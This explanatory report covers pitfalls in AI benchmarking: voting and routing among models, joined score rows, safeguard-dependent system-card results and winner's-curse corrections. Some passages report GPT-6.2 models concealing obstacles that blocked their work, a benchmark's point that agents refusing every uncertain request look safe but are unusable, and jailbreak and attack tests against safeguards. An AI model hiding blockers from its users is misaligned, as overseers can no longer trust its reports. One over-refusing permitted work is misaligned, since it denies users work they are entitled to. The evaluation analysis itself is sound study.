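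In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. That is only part of the explanation, because the models' individual scores also ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and every vote counted equally. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help a user who did not know which model was best.

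Chen found the same problem with voters of unequal ability, where two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on the difficult MMLU-Pro questions and 2 points below on an easier mix.

Agents built from one family of models can also share errors. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents, built from two Claude models with different prompts and feedback, on 55 software problems. On 23 problems, more than half of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed 42% of the problems, compared with an average of 36% for a single agent. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers describe their pool as close to the weakest possible test of diversity, and the result provides little evidence about agents from different companies.

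### Routers

A router chooses a configuration for each task before any of them has run. To build one, a developer collects tasks on which every configuration has already been graded and uses a program to convert each task description into a list of numbers. A simple router finds the most similar past tasks and picks the configuration that did best on them. More elaborate routers use a model trained to predict each configuration's chance of success. In both cases, the user pays for one run per task plus the small cost of the router.

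A router's choice matters only on tasks where some members succeed and others fail. Let d be the share of such tasks, g the gap between the union and the best single configuration, and e the share of those tasks on which the router picks a member that fails. The router then falls short of the union by d × e, so its gain over the best single configuration is g − d × e, which is positive only if e is below g/d. In the example, d is 100% and g is 40%, so the router has to choose correctly on more than 60% of tasks, which is the average for random choice.

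This break-even rule comes from Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*. They trained five versions of one model that differed only in random seed, and counted a geometry problem as covered if a version solved it in at least 10% of attempts. The versions disagreed on 23.3% of problems and the gap was 11.3 points, so a router had to be wrong on less than 48.2% of the disagreements to produce a gain. The three routers tested were wrong on 51.8%, 50.0% and 41.1%. The resulting changes were −0.8, −0.4 and +1.7 points, none distinguishable from zero.

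These routers may have had little to find. When the researchers randomly reassigned the stored results among the five versions, a gap of 9.6 points appeared by chance. In a control experiment, they added an advantage that depended on a visible feature of the prompt, and a router recovered 7.9 of 14.6 points. Routers can work when the task description predicts which configuration will succeed.

Luck seems to explain less of the gap in pools of different models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On their own benchmark of nine models, 93% of the gap between the best router and the union remained when they replaced single answers with the majority verdict of ten. Yet the best routers on the five benchmarks were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the union, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average.

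Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall, and much less about which model suits a particular question. Questions that at most three models could answer made up 14% of the nine-model benchmark and accounted for about 65% of the gap. Ten times more training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the beginning of each model's attempt, which would make a router more like a checker.

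Settings may be easier to route between than models. In *VidRouteBench* (2026), which covers video generation under different configurations, the router gained 0.188 on the benchmark's quality scale, out of a possible 0.642. The same method found almost no predictable differences among twelve commercial models on another benchmark. The paper's explanation is that one can often tell from the prompt whether a cheap setting will be good enough.

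### The share of the gap closed

These results are easier to compare on one scale:

share of the gap closed = (system − best single) / (union − best single).

For the vote in the example, this is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 50%. A selector scores 0% if it only matches the best single configuration, below zero if it does worse, and 100% if it is perfect.

The idea comes from algorithm selection, a field that studies how to choose among programs for hard computing problems. Different programs are fast on different problems, and a selector tries to pick the right one for each. The "single best solver" is the one program that performs best when used on every problem. The "virtual best solver" is an imaginary selector that always picks the best program for each problem. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the virtual best solver's score is the union score. Language model researchers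 usually call this solver the oracle. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares routers with baselines named Best Single and Oracle.

| Results | Selector | Best single | System | Union | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | vote of 3 | 60% | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Manrique and colleagues | vote of 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% | −78% |
| Shihab and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | checker | 87.3% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 21% |
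| Shihab and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | best router | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14% |
| Shihab and colleagues, GSM8K | best router | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 8% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 small models | best router | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 17% |

The routers measured on these tests close well under a fifth of the gap, and the true share may be smaller. After Shihab and colleagues corrected for picking the best of eleven policies, their data no longer showed that any policy beat the best single model. Li and colleagues' benchmark combines 15 datasets, and using the best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight, scores 73.1%. The best router scores slightly less, so its gain could come from classifying questions by type.

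The share of the gap closed is an unstable measure when the gap is small. Chen's basic router scored 90.6% against 90.1% for the best single model, which closes 9% of the gap, but the 95% interval runs from −67% to 50%. A router that tried to predict the best model directly closed −127% of the gap. GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths, sent every question to the strongest model and so closed 0%.

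The union score can also be an unrealistic target for a selector. On four-option questions, fifteen blind guessers would have a union score of 98.7%, slightly above the 98.4% of the fifteen models on Colombian law. Chen asked 79 GPQA-Diamond questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed the same ten questions. Some of the improvement that seems available to a selector on multiple-choice tests therefore probably comes from lucky guesses, which no selector could reliably exploit.

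### Comparing systems at equal cost

The vote in the example runs each task three times, and k attempts generally cost about k times as much as one. A fair comparison therefore gives the single configuration the same budget, for example by letting A answer each task three times and vote on its own answers. If A gives the same answers every time, it stays at 60% and the combination is the better use of the money. If A's failures are partly random, its own vote may score as high as the combination.

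Voting over repeated attempts can greatly amplify a configuration's tendency to be right or wrong. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and a configuration picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote of 63 independent attempts is then right about 95% of the time. If the configuration is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 5% of the time.

Mixing models has shown small gains at best when the number of answers is the same. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared a vote over nine answers pooled from their five versions with a vote over nine answers from the best version. The pooled vote scored 1.1 points higher on one test and 1.5 points lower on another, and they found no detectable improvement. Chen compared a vote over three answers from different models of similar strength with a vote over three from the best model. The mixed vote scored higher on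 all 60 splits of the data, by an average of 2.7 points.

A router can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than the best single model, because it runs only one model per question and can lower the cost. With a pool of 13 leading models, the best router that Li and colleagues tested could match the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model in the pool, at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers, including a commercial one with its own pool of models, could not match GPT-5's accuracy.

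A public dispute over unequal budgets followed xAI's release of Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI reported scores of 93.3 for Grok 3 and 90.8 for the smaller Grok 3 mini on the 2025 AIME. Both scores used cons@64 ("consensus at 64"), in which the model answers each question 64 times and its most frequent answer counts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected to xAI comparing these scores with 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. With one attempt per question, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini 82, both below o3-mini.

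The vote that produced the 93.3 does not use the answer key, so the 93.3 was not a union score, and anyone willing to pay for 64 attempts could run the vote. But the score did not show that Grok 3 was better than o3-mini at the same price. The vote also reversed the order of xAI's models, since Grok 3 mini was ahead of Grok 3 with one attempt and behind it with 64. Readers could not always work out the cost from the published results. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes xAI's results for its reasoning models as using "a large but unspecified amount of computation".

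## Using different configurations for different tests

A results page usually has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The tester may have run several configurations of the model and reported the best score on each benchmark, though most readers assume that a single configuration produced the whole row. Every score in the row is then a real measurement, but no single configuration may have achieved them all.

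Suppose configuration A scores 80% on a coding test and 50% on a writing test, and B does the reverse. A competing model scores 70% on both.

| Row | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Joined row | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Competitor | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The row that combines A's coding score with B's writing score beats the competitor by ten points on each test. But A loses to the competitor on writing, B loses to it on coding, and each has an average score five points below the competitor's.

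### How much joining can add

Let s(c, b) be the score of configuration c on benchmark b, and let there be n benchmarks with equal weight. Then

joined score = (max over c of s(c, 1) + … + max over c of s(c, n)) / n.

No configuration can beat the best score on any benchmark, so the joined score is at least as high as the best single configuration's average. It is also at most the union score, because the union can switch configurations at every task and the joined row can switch only between benchmarks. With the same weights throughout,

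best single configuration ≤ joined row ≤ union score.

Where the joined row falls in this range depends on how the tester groups the tasks. In the invented table of ten tasks, the joined row had two perfect scores when the first five tasks formed one test and the last five formed the other. If the odd-numbered tasks form one test and the even-numbered tasks the other, every configuration solves exactly three of five tasks on each test, so the joined row shows 60% twice, the same as every single configuration.

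Real benchmarks tend to fall in between. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 20 small models, using the best model for each dataset added 5.1 points to the best single model's score. Choosing the right model for every question would have added about five times as much.

### When a user could switch too

A joined row can describe something a user could do. Someone about to write code knows this before seeing any answer, so they can select the coding configuration without an answer key. If A and B are two settings on a menu, and all the user's work is clearly either coding or writing, the user can get 80% on both kinds of work.

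The tester still has to choose the configuration for each benchmark using tasks that don't count toward the score, or some of the gain will be luck. The user also needs access to every configuration in the row. And no configuration in this example is good for a task that needs both skills, such as writing a program together with its manual.

There is also an argument against requiring identical settings for every model. Evaluation frameworks commonly give all models the same prompt template, while companies that build products tune the prompt for each model. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on public and internal industry benchmarks and found that tuning greatly changed the ranking of models. Results from a shared prompt can therefore mislead a buyer who intends to tune. A table with different prompts can be fair if every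 model gets the same tuning effort and the page describes each column as the result of tuning for that task.

### Two requirements and two configurations

Safety decisions often involve several pass marks. Suppose a company requires a model to handle at least 70% of harmful requests safely and to complete at least 65% of legitimate ones. The company tests a cautious configuration and a permissive one.

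| Configuration | Safe | Useful | Passes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | 40% | no |
| Permissive | 55% | 95% | no |
| Average of the two | 75% | 67.5% | yes |
| Required | 70% | 65% | |

The average passes both thresholds because the cautious configuration raises the safety score and the permissive one raises the usefulness score. This is consistent with the proof that a plain average cannot pass a threshold that every configuration missed, since that proof concerns a single threshold and here a different configuration passes each one.

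Averaging the two criteria into one score also hides the problem. The two required rates average 67.5%. The cautious configuration averages exactly 67.5% and the permissive one 75%, so both would pass a test with a 67.5% threshold, although each fails one of the two requirements.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools over many steps, reports how often each of 13 models completed a prohibited action and how well it did on permitted tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had 4% unsafe completions and scored 72 on permitted tasks, while GPT-4o had 22% and scored 84. If passing required at most 15% unsafe completions and at least 75 on permitted tasks (limits invented for this example), each model would fail one test, but their averages of 13% and 78 would pass both.

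The benchmark's overall score can also obscure the trade-off. GPT-4.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (85.5 against 83.1), although it completed prohibited actions nearly four times as often (15% against 4%). Asif and colleagues warn that an agent that refuses every uncertain request can look safe while being unusable, and they conclude that a single ranking does not describe safety well.

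Combining the best results from different models into one row makes little difference when one model leads on nearly every measure. In that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol has the best or equal best result on every measure except usefulness on permitted tasks, where it scores 94 and Llama-3.3-70B scores 97. The combined row would therefore overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that measure by three points.

### What random mixing achieves

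The company could achieve the average scores in expectation by tossing a coin to choose the configuration for each request. Half the harmful requests would go to the cautious configuration and half to the permissive one, so the expected rate of safe handling would be (95 + 55)/2 = 75%. The same calculation gives 67.5% for usefulness. Tossing a coin doesn't require an answer key, so the company could deploy this mixture as a configuration in its own right.

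Some biased coins also work. If the cautious configuration gets a share q of the requests, the safety rate is 55 + 40q and the usefulness rate is 95 − 55q, so both requirements hold when q is between 37.5% and about 54.5%. But no coin can reproduce the joined row of A and B, because mixing averages their scores, while the joined row takes the higher score on each test. Mixing them equally gives 65% on each test.

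The effect on users depends on when the company tosses the coin. If it tosses once per user, half the users get a model that refuses or fails most legitimate requests, and the other half get one that mishandles 45% of harmful requests. The company's overall rates pass, but no user gets a model that handles both kinds of request well.

The loss appears if each user sends one harmful and one legitimate request. If the two outcomes are independent for a given configuration, the cautious configuration handles both correctly 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of the time, and the permissive one does so 0.55 × 0.95 = 52% of the time, for an average of 45.1%. A single configuration that only just met the requirements would do so 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time, slightly more often than the mixture, even though the mixture scores higher on each criterion separately.

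Tossing the coin for every request removes this difference. Over many requests, each user then gets 75% and 67.5%, which may be good enough if the requirements concern long-run rates. But each request still goes to a configuration that fails one of the requirements, and an attacker can exploit this by retrying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a harmful request five times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against the mixture, compared with 23% against the cautious configuration alone.

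### The paradox of multiple elections

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a closely related problem in political science. If people vote yes or no on three propositions in a referendum and each proposition is counted separately, the winning combination, such as no, yes and yes, may have received the fewest votes of the eight possible combinations.

Suppose three voters consider three propositions. The first votes yes, yes, no; the second yes, no, yes; and the third no, yes, yes. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, but no voter chose yes on all three. If the voters are configurations and the propositions are safety criteria, most configurations pass each criterion but none passes all three.

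This can happen with large electorates too. Brams and colleagues describe a California vote on several propositions in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. They discuss letting people vote on whole combinations instead. The equivalent in testing is to check each configuration against every requirement, then count how many pass.

After a referendum, the winning combination takes effect whether or not anyone voted for it. But joining benchmark scores from different configurations in one row does not create a configuration that a customer could install to get all those scores together.

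### A variant made for one leaderboard

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, contains a well-known example of a joined row. It included a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The score put the model in second place. The announcement also gave results on standard tests of knowledge, coding and image understanding.

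The Chatbot Arena entry was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version that people could download. Its answers were noticeably longer and chattier. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, added the downloadable version a few days later, and that version ranked around 32nd.

Meta had disclosed the difference, since it called the entry an experimental chat version and mentioned the optimisation in a note. LMArena replied that Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its rules. The objection is less to the test of the variant, which really did please voters, than to the placement of its score beside results for a model that ranked some thirty places lower. (Meta had also tried 27 private variants on the leaderboard beforehand, which raises the separate problem of picking winners from noisy results.)

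### A preview and a product

A related problem occurred with OpenAI's o3, when the company announced results for one version and later released another under the same name. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computing.

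OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On the same kind of puzzle, the foundation measured its score at 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released model differed from the preview, used less compute, and was not trained on ARC-AGI data, whereas the preview had trained on some of the public puzzles. A customer who bought o3 in April because of the 87.5% score would have got a different checkpoint running with far less compute.

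FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, showed a similar drop. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% for o3 in December, but Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, later measured about 10% for the released model. The cause is harder to identify here. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power. The two tests also used different versions of the problem set, one with 180 problems and the other with 290.

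The December measurements show what a larger computing budget could achieve, which helps people forecast progress. The lower scores do not show that those measurements were wrong. Combining the preview's scores with the released product's price and speed would be a mistake. Both sets of results are long out of date as a guide to what AI can do.

Changing how a model produces its answers can reverse a conclusion even when the weights stay the same. In a case from November 2026, further training raised a model's score by 16.7 points under greedy decoding (temperature 0). With thinking enabled, so that the model wrote out its working first, the same training lowered the score by 23.6 points. A developer who tested this benchmark with greedy decoding and the others with thinking could report an improvement that users of the thinking mode would never see.

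Neither figure alone measures the effect of the training. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists the decoding settings, the sample size, and the program that extracts answers among the first things to check when an evaluation no longer reproduces.

### One Claude model under two names

The companies that make the leading models publish system cards, long documents that describe how they tested a model before release. A card can contain hundreds of results, which may come from different configurations.

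Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights (*System Card*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The card's results come from the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

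The difference shows up in ordinary capability scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the release, quotes Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened, although the benchmark has no cybersecurity tasks.

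paddo notes a standard error of about two points per score and concludes that the gap is real. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores would be about 2.8 points, so a gap of 5.1 is a little short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence than the size of the gap, because it identifies a mechanism that affected particular tasks.

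Anthropic also handled safeguard interventions differently across tests. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Fable scored zero on any task where the safeguards were triggered. In the attack tests, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, took over the request, as it does in Anthropic's products. So even results labeled Fable do not all reflect the same response to a triggered safeguard.

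Most of the tests of harmful requests used Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable but lacks its additional safeguards. Anthropic also ran these tests on its chat site, claude.ai, where safety instructions in the prompt improved the results. A developer who uses the model with a different prompt cannot assume the same improvement. To test whether the model could run an influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant, which has no safeguards and doesn't match any released configuration.

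The label Mythos is slightly ambiguous. In most of the card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards, but the section on evaluation methods describes it as having none. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a result comes from the configuration that vetted customers use.

No released configuration produced every result in the card. For example, none has both Mythos's 60.9% score and Fable's protections. For general users, the closest to a full set of results is Fable's own capability scores plus the attack tests that Anthropic ran with production safeguards on.

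### When safeguards change the safety result

A safety test without safeguards gives a cautious estimate if the safeguards only block responses, since adding them can only help. The estimate may not be cautious if a safeguard hands the request to another model.

When Anthropic released the previous generation in June 2026, it measured the alignment of Mythos 5 (roughly, how far the model behaves as its developers intend) and inferred that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned because the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 generation, Anthropic measured the effect of the safeguards directly. According to the passage paddo quotes, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

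In one attack test with a strong automated attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from fallback responses rather than from the 2,826 responses by Fable 5.1 itself. In a separate test of computer use, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came from fallback models.

This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look somewhat better than it is. The safeguards divert the requests that look most dangerous, so Fable 5.1 answered an easier set, and the result does not show how it would have handled the rest. It does show that the safety rates of the weights and the product can differ, and that the product's may be worse.

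The earlier inference was still a reasonable approximation, since Anthropic describes the difference as slight. An inference from shared weights is weakest when the two configurations use different fallback models or prompts, so measuring the released product separately is safer.

### Effort, speed and early snapshots

A row of scores can combine different configurations of a single model if the tests used different levels of reasoning effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a log of corrections, one of which changes the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench from maximum to high. Another replaces "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. A user who relied on the original text would have chosen the wrong setting to reproduce the Vending-Bench result, or attributed some results to the wrong release.

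The November 2026 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice those prices. A buyer also needs to know which settings produced the headline scores.

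Fable 5.2 does not offer its top benchmark score, its standard price and quick replies in the same configuration. It scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which put it in first place. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the run averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times the median output of competing systems. Fast mode is up to 2.5 times faster, at double the token price. Even if it sped up every part of the work by that much, a task would still take 18 minutes and would cost about $53.

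Some of the safety evidence for this generation comes from other versions. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on November 9, using observations it had recorded on September 23 from an early snapshot. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Fable 5.1 is from the previous generation and has a different model name, so the gap may partly reflect differences in safeguards as well as in ability.

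The biology tests used Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought their task would be impossible to complete in 16 hours without the model. Teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to particular product interfaces and tool use. Better tools might have changed the result even with the same weights, so the exercise tested a configuration as well as a model.

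### GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards

OpenAI also tests different properties under different conditions. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model such as filters. The tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, also left out the safeguards used in the product. The tests for users under 18 ran with age-specific protections in place. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

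| Result | Configuration | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench | general safeguards on | everyone |
| Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench | same weights, looser safeguards | vetted users |
| Influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 | helpful-only variant | no customers |
| METR's view of Mythos 5.2 | early snapshot | no customers |
| Astra, harmful requests and jailbreaks | system safeguards off | no ordinary users |
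| Astra, users under 18 | age protections on | users known or thought to be under 18 |

The most striking mismatch is in cybersecurity. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of the ability to exploit software flaws. But the version released at launch blocked users from creating exploits. Before the release, OpenAI had announced that advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a group of testers.

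The 100% is therefore evidence of what the model can do if its protections fail or in the hands of approved users, not of what an ordinary customer could buy. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also keep their most capable cybersecurity configurations for approved users, so products on general sale are less capable than the laboratories know their models can be.

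Comparisons between models can introduce another mismatch. OpenAI takes its figures for earlier models from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions tested at launch. This is the right choice for someone deciding which model to use now, but a reader who copies an old score from a launch page into the new table may be comparing different versions and different graders. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

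### Instructions that change GPT-6.2's honesty

A few lines of instructions can affect a safety result, as with GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

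The improvement comes from the model and the instructions together. A company that connects GPT-6.2 to its own scaffold gets the same weights but not the Codex instructions, and would have to add similar ones itself. Instructions to report obstacles could also affect the coding score by changing how long an agent works or when it gives up. A fair row for Codex would therefore take both its coding score and its honesty score with the instructions in place.

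Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed improvements it made at the last minute. If so, the complaints and the benchmark scores may describe different versions of the model. Repeating the reviewers' tasks on the released version would settle the matter. OpenAI also accepts that the user experience still needs work, so the late changes may explain only some of the complaints.

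### Why laboratories test several versions

Most of these differences have a sensible purpose. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to measure what general users experience. If it tested only Fable for dangerous biological knowledge, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that a filter had blocked the answers. In the second case, someone who later found a way around the filter could get those answers.

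Removing refusals serves a similar purpose. A model that declines to plan an influence campaign may still be able to plan one well, and testing a helpful-only variant measures that ability separately from the model's willingness. Anthropic also gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, so they can see how much protection the training provides.

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without system-level safeguards to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough before other protections are added. It says these tests therefore measure only one layer of protection. Testing the layers separately helps find the weak one, whereas a test of the complete product might show only that something blocked the attack.

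Timing explains some of the remaining differences. Outside testers need access before the release for their findings to influence it, and the developer may keep changing the model while they work. Waiting for the final version would avoid the mismatch but leave less time to act on the findings.

These reasons justify having several rows in the score table but not merging them, because the most informative configuration depends on the claim. A claim that the model cannot help with a weapon needs results from a version with its refusals and filters removed. A claim that customers get a safe and capable product needs safety and capability results from the configuration that customers run.

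## Choosing the winner from noisy results

When a tester tries several configurations and reports the one that scored highest, noise in the results tends to make that score overstate the configuration's true performance. This effect, called the winner's curse, can occur even when the reported configuration is unchanged across every task and test. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

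### Twenty equal configurations

Suppose twenty configurations all have a true score of 50%, meaning that each would solve half of an endless supply of similar tasks. A tester runs each one on 500 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points.

If the twenty errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The top-scoring configuration should therefore score about 50 + 1.87 × 2.24 = 54.2%. If the bar is 53%, which none of the configurations truly meets, each has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, so at least one of the twenty passes nearly nine times in ten.

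| Configurations tried | Expected top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.6% |
| 20 | 54.2% |
| 100 | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 57.2% |

Most of the inflation in the best score comes from the first few tries. Adding tasks reduces it slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With 2,000 tasks instead of 500, the best of twenty would still score about 52.1%.

None of the individual measurements is biased. Write s(c) for the true score of configuration c and ŝ(c) for the measured one, which equals s(c) on average. The highest measured score is at least ŝ(c) for every c, so its average is at least s(c) for every c:

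average of max ŝ(c) ≥ max s(c).

The union score is above the best configuration's score for the same reason, with tasks in place of repetitions of the whole test. The two sides are equal only if the same configuration wins every repetition.

The winner's curse affects the reported score more than the choice of winner. Suppose the true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 2.24 points, the same as the noise. The winner of twenty configurations then scores about 5.9 points above the average, and half of that lead is real. Picking the winner is still sensible, but its score will drop by about 3 points on average when it is tested again.

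When a safety tester picks the configuration with the lowest measured failure rate, that rate tends to be lower than the configuration's true rate because of luck. If ten configurations each truly mishandle 2% of requests, and the tester tries 500 requests on each, the lowest measured rate will be about 1.1% on average. If the limit is 1.5%, at least one configuration will pass in about nine out of ten such tests.

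### Why shared tasks reduce the effect

Testers usually run all their configurations on the same tasks. If the 500 tasks happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together, so the only luck that helps one configuration beat the others is luck they don't share.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. The part of the error that is specific to one configuration then has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error, so

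expected inflation = 1.87 × 2.24 × √(1 − ρ) points.

Suppose all twenty configurations always solve 40% of the tasks, never solve another 40%, and solve the remaining 20% half the time. The correlation is 0.8, and the expected inflation falls from 4.2 points to 1.9. An easy set of tasks can still push every configuration above the threshold, but it would also do so if the tester tried only one.

### Correcting a leaderboard

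A public leaderboard has many entries and shared tasks, so arithmetic alone cannot tell us how much its top score is inflated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this for 14 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks in their snapshot from February 2026. They used a bootstrap, a technique that imitates new tests by resampling the tasks of an existing one. For the top position on SWE-bench Verified, it works like this:

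1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each drawn task.
2. Rank all the entries on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500. The difference shows how much the draw flattered it.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
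6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

Keeping all the results on a task together preserves the correlation between entries. The smaller sample handles near ties. If two entries are 0.4 points apart, the gap may be luck, but resampling all 500 tasks would treat it as real. With fewer tasks, the noise is large compared with such gaps, so nearly tied entries have nearly equal chances of coming out ahead.

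The correction lowers the score of the two entries tied for the lead on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%. Their order is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the same resamples, and the third-place entry did in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also computed a range of plausible ranks for each entry and grouped entries whose ranges share a rank. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 entries when the ranges cover 80% of the resamples, and 24 when they cover 95%.

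During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. Seven of these records beat the previous one by less than 0.9 points, the estimated inflation in the current leaders' scores. Leads that small were weak evidence of progress, though the seven record-holders may still have been better than their predecessors. The inflation may also have been different in 2025, when the leaderboard had fewer entries.

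| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The largest corrections are on the two tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

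Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In simulations with known true scores, the correction cut the average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, so 78.3% is a fairer estimate than 79.2%, though still an imprecise one.

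*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) uses data modelled on a public leaderboard for open models and finds that the reported winner is the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The sets of models that could plausibly be the best contain 8 to 35 models.

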